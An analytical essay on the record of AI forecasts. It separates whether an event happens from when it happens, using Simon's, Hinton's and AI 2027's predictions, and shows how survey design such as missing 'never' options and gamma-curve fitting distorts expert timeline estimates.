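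A forecaster who gave a firm date can still argue that the method behind it was bad. Suppose the forecaster had privately given a 30% chance that the method was worthless. The when forecast put 90% of its probability before the deadline if the method was sound, and 10% if it was worthless. G was then 0.66, so when the deadline passes, an 80% whether forecast falls to 58%, rather than to the 29% that would follow if the method were certainly sound. But if the event is still coming, the chance that the method was sound has dropped from 70% to about 21%, so the forecaster can't consistently blame the timing and then use the same method to name the next date. The defense is an excuse when the date was firm, no other evidence has arrived, and the forecaster revises neither the method nor the probability.

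### Chess

In a 1957 talk, printed in 1958, Herbert Simon made four predictions on behalf of himself and Allen Newell, another founder of AI research. He said that within ten years a computer would be the world chess champion, prove an important new mathematical theorem and write music that critics valued, and that most psychological theories would take the form of computer programs. Conversable Economist's *1957 when machines that think learn and create arrived* (2020) reprints the predictions. Simon gave no probabilities or range of dates.

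In 1968 the strongest chess programs were still well below master level, according to AGIRecord, an online catalog of AI predictions. Even so, forecasters had little reason to think that computers would never win. Chess has fixed rules and a clear winner, and the programs had improved since 1957, when they played only at a rudimentary level. If p had been 95% and nine tenths of the probability in the when forecast had been on dates that had passed, the formula alone would give 66%, and the improvement would justify a higher figure. It made sense to revise the date instead, and because ten years of work had left a large gap, the new forecast should have covered several decades.

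IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997. *ComputerChess History*, written before that match, called the defeat of human players inevitable but possibly still a few years away. The people closest to the problem were already almost certain that computers would win, although the original predicted date had long passed.

The chess forecast is a clear case of "right direction, wrong date", and Simon defended it on those terms. In an email exchange between Rapaport and Simon (1998), Simon called the four predictions "a highly successful exercise in futurology" and said that, in the same position, he would make them again for the same reasons. His defense is fair if the chess forecast is judged on whether a computer would become the best player. But this took four times as long as Simon had predicted, so repeating the forecast for the same reasons would repeat the error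 in the date.

### Any work a man can do

Simon's better-known claim is that machines would be capable, within twenty years, "of doing any work a man can do". AGIRecord cites Simon's 1965 book *The Shape of Automation for Men and Management*, which puts the deadline in 1985, while Muehlhauser dates the claim to 1960, which would put it in 1980. Muehlhauser also found that Simon expected people to keep many jobs, such as operating earth-moving equipment and serving customers face to face, because they would still have a comparative advantage in them. Simon was forecasting a capability, so high employment in 1985 was no evidence against the claim, but the inability of machines to do most of the work was.

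This time the other evidence did not support the forecast. By the mid-1970s most AI researchers had begun to realize how hard the problem was. The historian Daniel Crevier, whom Muehlhauser quotes, wrote that at the end of the 1970s the intelligent machine seemed no closer than it had a decade earlier. Companies invested heavily in AI in the 1980s, but mostly in expert systems for narrow tasks such as configuring computer orders. A forecaster in 1985 should therefore have applied the formula almost in full, which lowers an 80% whether forecast to about 29%.

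There was one good reason to start higher than 80%. Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, pointed out in 1961 that if the brain is a machine, a computer with enough memory could in principle imitate it. He added that this gave no indication of speed, and that nobody could yet describe the brain in the necessary detail. Because his argument never implied a date, a missed deadline doesn't weaken it. Someone it had persuaded to start at 95% would have ended at about two thirds.

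Many researchers never shared Simon's timetable. In a 1972 survey of 67 British and American computer scientists, 27% expected adult-level machine intelligence within 20 years, 32% in 20 to 50 years, and 42% in more than 50 years. Only the last group can still be right, and its answer has no upper limit, so it covers both "very late" and "never".

As of 2026, machines still cannot do every kind of human work. If current central estimates are right and AGI arrives in the 2030s, Simon's date was about half a century too early. In that case, a forecaster who cut the whether forecast to 29% in 1985 was reasonable at the time but gave less than even odds to an event that will happen.

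The mathematician I. J. Good came closer to separating the two judgments. In 1959 Good thought it "odds on" that someone would build a really useful artificial brain within 100 years, and guessed that, if so, it would take 20 years, multiplied or divided by one and a half. That is a whether forecast with a horizon of 2059 and a when forecast of roughly 1972 to 1989. Between 1962 and 1970 Good's date slipped 16 years, from 1978 for machines that would transform science to 1994, give or take ten years, for an "ultraintelligent machine". When an overconfident when forecast fails, it also lowers the whether forecast too far. If "odds on" meant 60% and nine tenths of the when forecast fell before 1989, Good's whether forecast should have dropped to 13% by then. Today that looks far too low, because the range of dates was too narrow.

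### Radiologists

In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of deep learning, said that people should stop training radiologists because it was "completely obvious" that deep learning would do better than them within five years. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) marks the prediction as missed because the number of US radiologists rose 17.3% between 2014 and 2023, from 30,723 to 36,024. A 2025 projection is that the number will grow another 25.7% by 2055 and that the shortage of radiologists will persist.

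These figures test whether AI displaced radiologists, which the advice about training depended on, but not whether software reads scans better than radiologists do, which is what Hinton predicted. Hospitals can employ more radiologists even as the software improves, if they order more scans or if the job includes work the software doesn't do.

For displacement, a forecaster in 2021 should have concluded that even the predicted direction had been wrong so far, since the workforce was growing. For performance, the answer depends on how literally one takes "completely obvious". If it meant 99% confidence that deep learning would ever do better, and 99% confidence that, if it did, it would do so within five years, then its failure to do so by 2021 should have cut confidence that it ever would to about 50%. Few people would have gone that low, which suggests that "completely obvious" described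 Hinton's confidence that deep learning would eventually do better, and that he had not thought as hard about the five years.

However, the advice to stop training radiologists depended on the predicted date being right. A hospital that followed it in 2016 would have made a shortage worse, even if software does eventually replace radiologists.

### Is AGI always twenty years away?

Skeptics often say that AGI has been twenty years away since the 1950s, and conclude that the forecasts are worthless. The usual evidence is *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To* (Armstrong and Sotala, 2012), which analyzed 257 predictions. Of these, 95 gave a date for human-level AI, most often 15 to 25 years after the prediction, among experts and non-experts alike. The paper found no support for the related joke that people predict AI will arrive just before their own deaths.

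Grace (2016), in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, found that Armstrong and Sotala's comparison of experts with non-experts had used a spreadsheet column that recorded how people arrived at a prediction, not whether they were experts. Armstrong then reanalyzed the sparse data by group. Overall, 36% of the predictions were 10 to 25 years ahead, so "twenty years" is a common answer, but most predictions were nearer or further away. The share in that range was 54% among AGI researchers but only 27% among other AI researchers, and 23% of the other researchers' predictions were more than 75 years ahead.

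It is also wrong to say that forecasters have "always" put human-level AI 20 years away. Muehlhauser reports that the collection contains only three individual predictions of human-level AI published between 1971 and 1992, and that about 70% of the individual forecasts come from the earliest AI scientists, a close-knit group of futurists from the 1990s and one series of interviews in 2011 and 2012. So most of the forecasts come from different people at different times, and few show one person postponing the same date. AI Impacts' *Accuracy of AI Predictions* (2015) describes weak evidence that forecasters tend to answer "around 20 years" but little evidence that this is a bias. AI Impacts considers it more plausible that the forecasts are distorted because optimists are more likely to become AI researchers and short forecasts are more likely to be published.

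Even one person who always said "twenty years" could be rational. Suppose that AGI, if it ever comes, has a 3.4% chance of arriving in each year that it has not yet arrived. The median wait is then 20 years, and it stays 20 years for as long as AGI has not arrived. The predicted date becomes one year later with every year that passes, much like the date for preventing metastasis in Japan's surveys.

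Confidence that AGI will ever come should still fall. Each 20 years without it halves the odds. Someone who started at 80%, or 4 to 1, in 1957 should have been at 33%, or 1 to 2, by 2017 if they had learned nothing else. The complaint is right that a forecaster who repeats "twenty years" for six decades needs other evidence of progress to stay as confident.

Recent forecasts don't fit the pattern of a predicted date that keeps getting later. Central estimates have moved from mid-century to the 2030s in about five years, though the comparison is rough because the older and newer figures come from different groups using different methods.

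## Have recent AI forecasts been wrong about dates, about outcomes or about both?

Simon's forecasts gave dates that were far too early. Most forecasts of AI capabilities since 2023 have been wrong in the other direction, with events happening well before the dates experts gave. AI company leaders still tend to give dates that are too early, though usually by months rather than decades. Forecasts that AI would barely show in economic statistics by now have been correct.

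### Mathematics came decades early

The largest error concerns the Millennium Prize Problems, seven mathematics problems for which the Clay Mathematics Institute offered a million dollars each in 2000. AI Impacts has asked AI researchers when AI will solve a long-standing open problem of this kind. VentureBeat's *Survey says there's a 50% chance AI beats humans at all tasks* reported that the forecast in Grace and colleagues' late 2023 survey was 27 years, or about 2050. In the next survey, in December 2024, the median was about four years later, at about 2054, according to Todd (2026), *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*.

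In September 2026, 21 months after the second survey, an AI from OpenAI solved one of the seven problems, which concerns the equations of fluid flow. By October, AI had solved hundreds of other open problems. In November, the mathematician Levent Alpöge, working with Anthropic's model Claude, proved the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 about prime numbers (Understanding AI, *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*, 2026). The researchers' median date was about 28 years too late.

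A median is a poor guide to how likely the researchers thought an early date was. Spreading their 50% evenly over the 30 years to 2054 gives about 3% for the first 21 months. The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), a regular survey by the Forecasting Research Institute, asked for probabilities by fixed dates. The median expert in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) gave a 60% chance that AI would solve or substantially help to solve a Millennium problem by 2040. Aigazine's *LEAP Experts Forecast 18% of Work Hours AI-Assisted by 2030* gives 20% for 2030, or about 4% a year, and the event came within about a year. The experts disagreed widely. Wladawsky-Berger (2025) reports forecasts for 2040 of 81% in the top quartile and 30% in the bottom one. Todd had given 7% for the end of 2027.

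These are mainly errors about the date. A median of 2054 means that the researchers thought AI would more likely than not solve such a problem eventually, and the typical LEAP expert thought it would more likely than not do so by 2040. But some people may have doubted the outcome itself. In Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026), a collection of mathematicians' responses to OpenAI's October announcement, Tim Santens says that one of the results had seemed "complete science fiction". Todd recalls that Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, was one of the few who predicted such progress, in July 2025, and that the AI critic Gary Marcus called the prediction "pure fantasy". Neither phrase comes with a date, so each could mean "never" or only "not this decade".

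The researchers also got the order of events wrong. In the 2023 survey, their date for HLMI was 2047. They therefore expected machines that can do every task to arrive slightly before a machine that could solve a Millennium problem, but the latter came first.

Skeptics had treated the Millennium problems as a test of when to worry about AI. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson writes in *The Age of Wonders and Terrors* (2026) that twenty years ago even conservative computer scientists would have said the time to panic was when AI solved Millennium problems. He complains that people now deny having doubted that AI could solve them and name some new feat as the real test. Like a forecaster who keeps postponing a date, a skeptic who always has another test never has to concede. A skeptic could fairly reply that solving the problems turned out to need less general ability than anyone had assumed,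 so it was never a good test. But that means admitting a mistake about how AI's abilities fit together, which should also lower confidence in the next test.

### Benchmarks and task length

Mathematics was the extreme case of a wider pattern. Todd's review compares forecasts with results on several other measures:

| Measure | Forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics problems) | Todd: 32% by the end of 2026 | 40% at the end of 2025, 94% by September 2026 |
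| LiveCodeBench Pro (hard programming problems) | Todd: 23% by the end of 2026 | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Share of work tasks done with AI's help | Most forecasters: 4% by the end of 2025 | 5.7% |
| Combined yearly revenue rate of OpenAI and Anthropic | Superforecasters: $90 billion by the end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |

Todd made the two benchmark forecasts in or after August 2025 as a member of LEAP. He was more optimistic than most of the panel, so the typical forecast was further off. By his account, the general public and superforecasters, who have the best records at predicting geopolitical events, underestimated progress the most, while AI experts underestimated it by less.

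The forecasts of task length failed fastest. Between April 20 and May 11, 2026, LEAP asked how long a software task AI would be able to complete by the end of the year with an 80% success rate, counting the time a human expert would need. When the survey opened, the best result was 1.5 hours. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the median answers were 3.4 hours among experts, 3.5 among superforecasters and 3 among the public. On May 8, with the survey still open, METR published a result of 3 hours and 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model. (Todd says AI reached the 3-hour level in April, probably because he counts from the model's release.)

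The experts' median implies that task length would double about every seven months, which was already slower than the recent trend. In April, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) had reported estimated doubling times of 4 months from Kokotajlo and 4.5 months from Lifland. Starting from the same 1.5 hours, those rates give 5.5 to 6.4 hours by the end of December. Todd had forecast 6 hours and was on track in October. The same LEAP experts expected AI to manage eight-hour tasks in 2030, and the superforecasters expected it in 2028. If Todd is right about December and the doubling continues, AI will manage eight-hour tasks early in 2027.

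Todd gives two reasons why his own forecasts were too slow. AI had begun to improve faster in 2024, but in early 2025 he couldn't tell whether this would last, so he often forecast progress halfway between the old trend and the new one. He also misread benchmark scores. On a steady exponential trend, a score takes as long to rise from 2% to 4% as from 10% to 20%. Someone who thinks in percentage points would expect the second rise to reach only 12%, and so would forecast slow progress just before scores rise quickly.

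### Some forecasters were close

Another group did much better. In early 2025, 421 people answered a forecasting survey from the AI Digest website, and Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* compares their median answers with the results in December. The median forecast for FrontierMath was 40%, and the result was 40.7%. On RE-Bench, a set of machine learning problems on which human experts score 1, the median forecast was 1.1 and the result was 1.13. The forecasts were too low for simple computer tasks (60% against a result of 72.6%) and professional cybersecurity puzzles (62% against 82%).

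Forecasters overestimated the top score on SWE-bench Verified, which tests whether AI can fix real software bugs. They expected 88%, but the best model reached 80.9%. Some had reasoned that scores rise quickly to about 90% once they reach the steep part of the curve. Epoch AI found that the models it had run on the test had together solved only 87% of the problems. Forecasters can therefore misjudge the highest achievable score even on a benchmark, where it ought to be 100%.

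Half of the group expected HLMI by 2030, far sooner than researchers in the AI Impacts surveys, and this probably helped their forecasts. They forecast 40% on FrontierMath for the end of 2025, while Todd, answering months later, forecast 32% for the end of 2026. But even this group badly underestimated revenue. They expected OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI to be earning a combined $16 billion a year by December 2025, and the actual figure was $30.4 billion. Part of the gap is due to an outdated starting figure of $4.7 billion in the survey, but Epoch AI thinks more of it is due to revenue growing nearly fivefold in a year.

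### Did AI write 90% of the code?

The leaders of AI companies have mostly forecast developments too early. In 2025 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, forecast that AI would be writing 90% of code within months. AI Forecast Ledger gives the forecast a deadline of 2025 and marks it as missed. In an October 2026 securities filing, Anthropic reported that Claude had written over 90% of the company's code contributions in September, according to Infobae's *Claude wrote more than 90% of Anthropic's code in September...* (2026).

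Whether that is the event Amodei predicted depends on whose code he meant. If he meant code at Anthropic, the forecast came true by September 2026 at the latest, about nine months after the Ledger's deadline, so only the date was wrong. If he meant all code, Anthropic's figure is not useful evidence, because a company that builds coding models and whose employees are keen to use them is about the most favorable case. On this reading, the forecast had not come true by the end of 2025 and may still not have.

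Anthropic's engineers increasingly direct and review coding work instead of typing the code themselves, and according to the filing, each engineer contributes over 45 times as much code per day as in 2024. Much of the 90% of code that Claude writes must therefore be code that nobody would have written by hand. AI can write 90% of the code while engineers are still needed for most decisions, so the figure is weaker evidence about the automation of their jobs than it seems.

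The Ledger has settled five of its 11 forecasts, and four of them were misses: Amodei's; Hinton's about radiologists; Elon Musk's that AI would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025; and one by Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, that AI agents would join the workforce that year. The one hit was a bet by the AI safety researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky that AI would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. The Ledger sets out to log the loudest predictions, so one would expect a low score. Todd is kinder to the company leaders. He thinks someone who heard them say something was six months away, and allowed six to 18 months for it, would have done pretty well.

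Anthropic has also made a bigger forecast, that "powerful AI" will arrive by early 2027, and that date is close. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* follows an essay by Amodei in defining this as AI that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields and can prove unsolved theorems, write extremely good novels and build difficult codebases from scratch. AI has already proved unsolved theorems, so graders will have to decide how many of the other criteria it can fail before the forecast counts as missed.

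### Grading *AI 2027*

*AI 2027*, a scenario by Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025), is one of the easiest forecasts to check because it attaches numbers to AI's progress from unreliable agents in 2025 to superintelligence at the end of 2027. The group later explained that 2027 had been the single most likely year when they published it, and that their medians were somewhat later.

Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, calculated a pace for each numerical prediction, where 100% means that reality moved as fast as the scenario. The average was about 65% in February 2026 and, with more data, nearer 75% by July. In August, Lifland and colleagues put it at 70 to 90%.

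That range implies new dates for the scenario, in which AI goes from fully automated coding to superintelligence during 2027, between 21 and 33 months after publication. At 90% of the scenario's pace, this would happen between about March 2027 and spring 2028. At 70%, it would happen between about October 2027 and early 2029. So if the pace holds, the scenario's dates are wrong by between a few months and a little over a year, which is a small error for a forecast that many people considered absurd. The pace may not hold, though. When Lifland and Kokotajlo did this calculation with 65%, they also allowed for slower growth in computing power and staff, and their dates moved to between mid-2028 and mid-2030.

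The average covers very different results. OpenAI's annual revenue reached about $20 billion in 2025, slightly above the predicted $18 billion. Its valuation reached $500 billion in October, four months later than predicted. The best SWE-bench Verified score had risen from 72% to only 74.5% by mid-2025, while the scenario predicted 85%. Lifland and Kokotajlo found that their initial estimate of how much AI speeds up software engineers had been too high. Their estimate for the end of 2025 was close to the one they had originally assumed for the beginning of the year. The average also depends on how it is calculated. Averaging by category gives 58 to 66%, while counting every prediction equally gives a mean of 75% and a median of 84%.

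A critique on Second Thoughts objects that the measured speedup was only 17% of what the scenario predicted, and that the 65% mostly reflects benchmark scores and data center construction, which don't directly measure what AI can do in the real world. That is a fair complaint about the February figure, but revenue is a real-world measure, and it has since exceeded the scenario's forecast. Todd notes that *AI 2027* had the largest AI company earning $38 billion a year in September 2026, when Anthropic was earning around $65 billion.

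### The AI Futures Project changes its dates

The same forecasters have revised their own dates several times, in both directions. Before *AI 2027* came out, Kokotajlo's median for the "intelligence explosion", in which AI starts to speed up its own development dramatically, had already slipped from 2027 to 2028, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*. By the end of 2025 his median even for the Automated Coder, which comes before the explosion, was late 2029. Then the dates came forward again:

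| Date of forecast | Kokotajlo's median for the Automated Coder | Lifland's median |
|---|---|---|
| End of 2025 | late 2029 | early 2032 |
| April 2026 | mid-2028 | mid-2030 |
| August 2026 | November 2027 | January 2030 |

In eight months, Kokotajlo's expected wait fell from about four years to 15 months. In April he and his colleagues gave several reasons. METR had revised its measure of task length, new models had kept to the faster trend, and one of them, Claude Opus 4.6, had impressed Kokotajlo so much that he cut his estimate of the task length required for an Automated Coder from three years to one.

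In their November update, Lifland and colleagues all came to expect a superhuman AI researcher during 2027. The update followed a report in which METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its AI about twice as fast as its historical rate, and guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the acceleration. Lifland and his co-authors take AI's contribution to be a factor of 1.7, roughly 2 to the power 0.8. By that measure, actual progress is five months ahead of the *AI 2027* scenario. Less than three months earlier, even Kokotajlo's version of their model, the most aggressive, had implied less than a 4% chance of a speedup that large in November.

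There are reasons to be careful with the new date. METR would not be surprised by an overall speedup of 1.3 to 3 times. At the low end, AI's part would be only about 1.2, leaving much less to explain. Simple extrapolations put the superhuman researcher between July 2027 and mid-2028. The group also kept only the simulated futures from its old model that matched METR's estimate, which gave a median of February 2027. That median relies on the least likely futures in a model that had just failed to predict METR's estimate. The authors say they haven't worked out why the model was wrong.

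Several other people shortened their forecasts at the same time. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, reports that the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel now expects superintelligence by 2030 and that the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano sees a risk of AI takeover within a year, though many skeptics remain. Those who shortened their forecasts were reacting to the same report, so their agreement adds little evidence beyond the report itself.

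All these revisions concern when transformative AI would arrive, not whether it would, because the dates assume no deliberate slowdown. The pattern looks better than moving the date back one year every year. Forecasters who can predict the direction of their next revision should already have made it, so honest revisions should go both ways, as these have. Three moves in the same direction during 2026 might mean that the group was reacting too slowly to the evidence, but three is too few to tell.

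### The economy has hardly changed

Forecasts about the wider economy have a better record. Todd writes that he and most other forecasters expected no large effects on GDP or employment by now, and there have been none. The US economy did grow at an annual rate of 4.3% in the third quarter of 2026, partly because companies were investing in AI (Axios, *U.S. economy grew at rapid 4.3% pace in third quarter*, 2026). But building data centers raises GDP whether or not using them makes anyone more productive. Output per hour was 2.1% higher than a year earlier, the low end of its range over the past two years (US Bureau of Labor Statistics, *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent...*, 2026).

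These figures are consistent with AI companies' record revenue. Even $100 billion a year is only about a third of 1% of US output, so sales can grow several times faster than anyone expected and still not show up in national statistics. *AI 2027* also correctly predicted that AI agents acting as personal assistants would struggle to find many users in 2025. Altman's forecast that agents would join the workforce failed. Epoch AI's forecasters overestimated public concern, expecting 2% of Americans to name computers or technology as the country's most important problem, when about 0.6% did.

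Correct forecasts of little change deserve only modest credit, because economies usually change little from year to year. A harder test will be whether AI assists in 18% of US work hours by 2030, as LEAP's median expert expects. That is roughly four times the level when the panel answered.

### Why a short record makes forecasts look slow

Two years is long enough to refute a forecast that AI will never do something, but not a forecast that it eventually will. Dates have a similar problem. If researchers expected an event in 2054 and it happens in 2026, the mistake is obvious at once, but if it is really going to happen in 2090, the mistake won't be visible until 2054. In a short record, distant forecasts can therefore only turn out too slow. Only forecasts with close deadlines can turn out too fast, and these come disproportionately from people who expect rapid change. It isn't surprising,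 then, that AI Impacts' researchers look slow and the Ledger's company leaders look hasty.

The number of questions also matters. If researchers correctly judge that each of ten unrelated milestones has a 3% chance of arriving in the next 21 months, there is still a 26% chance that at least one will arrive. Anyone who hears only about that one will think the researchers' forecasts were far too late. AI Impacts asked about 39 tasks, so the Millennium Prize forecast alone isn't enough to show that the survey's dates are generally too late.

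Forecasts of a score on a fixed day are better evidence, because they can miss in either direction. LEAP's forecasts of FrontierMath, LiveCodeBench Pro and task length were all too low, so typical experts seem to have underestimated recent progress on such tests. Todd attributes much of the error to a single doubt, whether the faster trend that began in 2024 would last. It did, but if it had faded, many of the same forecasts would have been too high. Because the misses largely share a cause, they are closer to one observation than to many independent ones.

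A good record of forecasting benchmark scores doesn't show who is right about AGI either. In the AI Digest survey, people who expected HLMI by 2030 predicted higher scores than those who expected it later, but were no more accurate. Epoch AI points out that people can agree on how fast scores will rise and still disagree about AGI by decades. It contrasts Lifland with Ege Erdil, a co-founder of the AI company Mechanize, who expects AGI to take several decades. Much of their disagreement is about how well benchmark scores measure progress towards AGI. If Erdil is right, scores could keep beating forecasts for years without AGI arriving much sooner.

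## How do AI timeline surveys mix the two judgments, and how could they separate them?

Lifland and Erdil disagree by decades about when AGI will arrive, and any survey that asks for dates can measure a gap like theirs. But surveyors can't tell people who expect AGI very late from people who never expect it unless respondents can say "never", and most surveys don't let them. For instance, most US adults surveyed by Sacher and colleagues don't expect AI to be capable of a Nobel-level discovery by 2030. This group could include people who expect it in 2032 and people who think no machine will ever do it.

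### A box marked "never"

Müller and Bostrom's *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (2016) did let respondents answer "never". In 2012 and 2013 they sent a short questionnaire to about 550 people and received 170 answers. The recipients were participants in conferences on AI, members of Greece's AI association and the 100 most-cited authors in the field. Their "high-level machine intelligence" was less demanding than the HLMI of the later AI Impacts surveys, since it only had to carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical human. Assuming that science would continue without major disruption, respondents named the years by which they saw a 10%, 50% and 90% chance that such AI would exist. For each level, they could pick any year up to 5000 or tick a box marked "never".

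The median years were 2022, 2040 and 2075. Two people ticked "never" at the 10% level, seven at the 50% level and 28 at the 90% level. These ticks contain whether forecasts, because anyone who thinks the chance will never reach 90% has a p below 90%. If everyone who ticked the box at one level also ticked it at the higher ones, the respondents divide like this:

| Chance that such AI will ever exist | People | Share |
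|---|---|---|
| Under 10% | 2 | 1% |
| 10% to 50% | 5 | 3% |
| 50% to 90% | 21 | 12% |
| 90% or more | 142 | 84% |

About one respondent in six had real doubts, but most of the doubters still thought the event more likely than not.

Müller and Bostrom left the "never" answers out of their averages, so the median years describe only the people who gave a year. This makes little difference to the median at the 50% level. At the 90% level, counting "never" as later than every year would move the median to about the 60th percentile of the dated answers. The paper's summary says experts see a nine in ten chance by 2075, and that date is therefore somewhat too early.

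Some of the answers also conflict. Before asking for dates, Müller and Bostrom asked which research approaches might contribute most to such AI, and about 30 people (17.8%) chose "No method will ever contribute to this aim". Anyone who believed that should have ticked "never" at all three levels, but only two people ticked it at the 10% level. Perhaps the others meant that no single method would be enough, but nobody asked them.

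Far more people answered "never" in an earlier poll. In 2006 the organizers of AI@50, a Dartmouth College conference marking the fiftieth anniversary of AI's founding workshop, asked the audience when machines would at the earliest be able to simulate learning and every other aspect of human intelligence. Of 123 people, 41% chose "never" and 41% chose "more than 50 years". Someone who picks "never" presumably thinks it more likely than not, so the fair comparison is with the 4% who chose "never" at the 50% level in Müller and Bostrom's survey. The two surveys had different audiences and asked about different events. A machine could do most jobs without having every aspect of human intelligence, so part of the tenfold difference probably comes from the definitions.

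### The same event, asked about in two ways

AI Impacts surveyed AI researchers in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024. Each question about dates has two framings, and each respondent sees only one. In the fixed-years framing, respondents give the probability that a milestone will have arrived within periods such as 10, 20 and 50 years. In the fixed-probabilities framing, they give the number of years until the chance reaches 10%, 50% and 90%. Neither framing includes a "never" option.

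Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, set out the raw answers from 2023. These are the medians:

| Question | HLMI | FAOL |
|---|---|---|
| Years until a 10% chance | 5 | 40 |
| Years until a 50% chance | 20 | 70 |
| Years until a 90% chance | 50 | 100 |
| Chance within 10 years | 10% | 0% |
| Chance within 20 years | 30% | 2% |
| Chance within 40 years (HLMI) or 50 years (FAOL) | 50% | 10% |

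For FAOL, the fixed-years group gave a median chance of 10% within 50 years, while the fixed-probabilities group gave a median of 70 years until a 50% chance. Both can be right only if the chance rises by 40 percentage points in the two decades after 2073. For HLMI, the fixed-years group gave 40 years until a 50% chance, and the fixed-probabilities group gave 20. Grace and colleagues found the same pattern after fitting curves to the answers, with 34 years in the fixed-years framing and 17 in the other. Fixed-years questions have produced later dates in every round they report, and they don't know which framing is more accurate.

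One possible cause is the lack of a "never" option. A respondent who gives FAOL an 80% chance of ever happening can answer every fixed-years question truthfully, but has no truthful answer to "how many years until a 90% chance?" They must invent a year, skip the question or enter something absurd. Some seem to have entered huge numbers. The mean answers for FAOL were 508,000 years to a 10% chance, 784,000 to a 50% chance and 1.01 million to a 90% chance. Roughly 390 people were asked this way, so two to four answers of 100 million years at each level would be enough to produce these means. Such answers probably mean "never", since nobody has a theory of AI that predicts FAOL in 100 million years.

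The mean answers for HLMI were 41 years for a 10% chance, 1,310 years for a 50% chance and 457,000 years for a 90% chance. Extreme answers were therefore common enough to matter only at the 90% level, where anyone who thinks there is more than a 10% chance that HLMI never happens has no year to give. For FAOL, extreme answers appear even at the 10% level, so a few people seem to have given it less than a 10% chance of ever happening.

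*Subjective Experience in AI Systems* (Dreksler, Caviola and colleagues, 2025) provides a better test, because it used both framings and asked separately for the chance of "never". The event was an AI system having subjective experience, the capacity to feel and perceive. The median chance of "never" was 10% among 582 AI researchers and 25% among 825 US adults. At least half of the public therefore gave the event no more than a 75% chance, so they had no truthful answer when asked in what year the chance would reach 90%. That fixed-probabilities question didn't let them select "never", and the public's median answer was 2075. In the fixed-years framing, the public's median chance by 2100 was only 60%.

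Dreksler and colleagues warn that the lack of a "never" option may have pulled their fixed-probabilities dates earlier. It almost certainly did at the 90% level, but it explains much less at the 50% level, the one newspapers quote. Few researchers seem to give HLMI less than an even chance of ever arriving, yet the framing still doubles the wait. The framing effect also appears for the automation of retail salespeople, which few people can have thought would never happen. When Dreksler and colleagues fitted a curve to each person's answers, the median forecasts in the two framings did not differ significantly. A "never" option would therefore correct the later dates, but researchers would still have to ask in both framings.

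### A curve that ends in certainty

AI Impacts fits a gamma distribution, a standard two-parameter curve, to each respondent's three answers, then averages the curves to get a forecast for every year. The 2047 and 2116 dates come from this average, which its *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023) calls the "aggregate forecast".

A gamma curve always rises to 100%, so fitting one sets p to 1 in the formula F(t) = p × G(t) for every respondent, much as Fisher and Pry did for any technology that had taken a few percent of its market. The median fixed-years answers for FAOL were 0% within 10 years, 2% within 20 and 10% within 50. A gamma curve fits these answers well and reaches 50% after about 158 years, 90% after about 366 and 99% after about 620, but a respondent who gave them never expressed a view on these later dates. The same answers would also suit someone who gives FAOL a 12%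 chance of ever happening and thinks that, if it does, it will probably come within 50 years.

The date is also sensitive to small changes in the answers. If this respondent had answered 3% and 15% instead of 2% and 10%, the curve would reach 50% after about 123 years, 35 years earlier. This sensitivity may be why the aggregate date for FAOL moved 48 years, from 2164 to 2116, between the 2022 and 2023 surveys. Half of the respondents gave probabilities only for the next 50 years, so their contribution to the 2116 date comes entirely from the shape of the curve. The 2047 date for HLMI is less sensitive because it lies within the 40 years that those respondents considered.

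Even in the short run, the gamma curve distorts some answers. It has two parameters, so it can match two points exactly but not three. Adamczewski found that the method AI Impacts used gave very poor fits for more than 15% of respondents, and that the worst-fitting point was always the 10% or the 90% one. One respondent gave a 90% chance within 150 years, but the fitted curve gave 99.98%, which reduced the chance of "later or never" from one in ten to one in 5,000.

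### One reanalysis, three changes

Adamczewski replaced the gamma curves with flexible ones that pass through all three points, which made little difference to the aggregate. Two other changes mattered more. The first was to treat HLMI and FAOL as two wordings of the same question and give them equal weight. Readers had complained about the gap between them. *AI Impacts Survey*, a review on LessWrong, says the contrast "makes no sense". Adamczewski also checked 20 articles that cited the survey and found that, of the seven that quoted either result, six gave only the earlier HLMI date and none gave only FAOL. Pooling the two means writers don't have to choose which to quote, but it also averages over whatever made respondents answer differently, such as the condition about science continuing.

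The second was to take the median respondent's probability for each year instead of the mean.

| Version | 20% chance by | 50% chance by | 80% chance by |
|---|---|---|---|
| HLMI, AI Impacts' method | 2031 | 2047 | 2110 |
| FAOL, AI Impacts' method | 2051 | 2110 | 2843 |
| Both, Adamczewski's method | 2048 | 2073 | 2103 |

Adamczewski's calculation gives a FAOL date six years earlier than the published 2116. The average curve doesn't reach 80% until 2843, which is the clearest sign that the FAOL answers contain some hidden "nevers". The curve can take eight centuries to reach 80% if a sizable minority of respondents adds little probability to it, and no plausible view of technology puts the event in the 29th century.

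Adamczewski sensibly recommends that writers quote two points on the curve, such as 20% by 2048 and 80% by 2103, rather than just the median year. But the remaining 20% still mixes "after 2103" with "never", because the flexible curves also end at 100%. The questionnaire didn't collect a separate probability for "never", so no processing of the answers can recover one.

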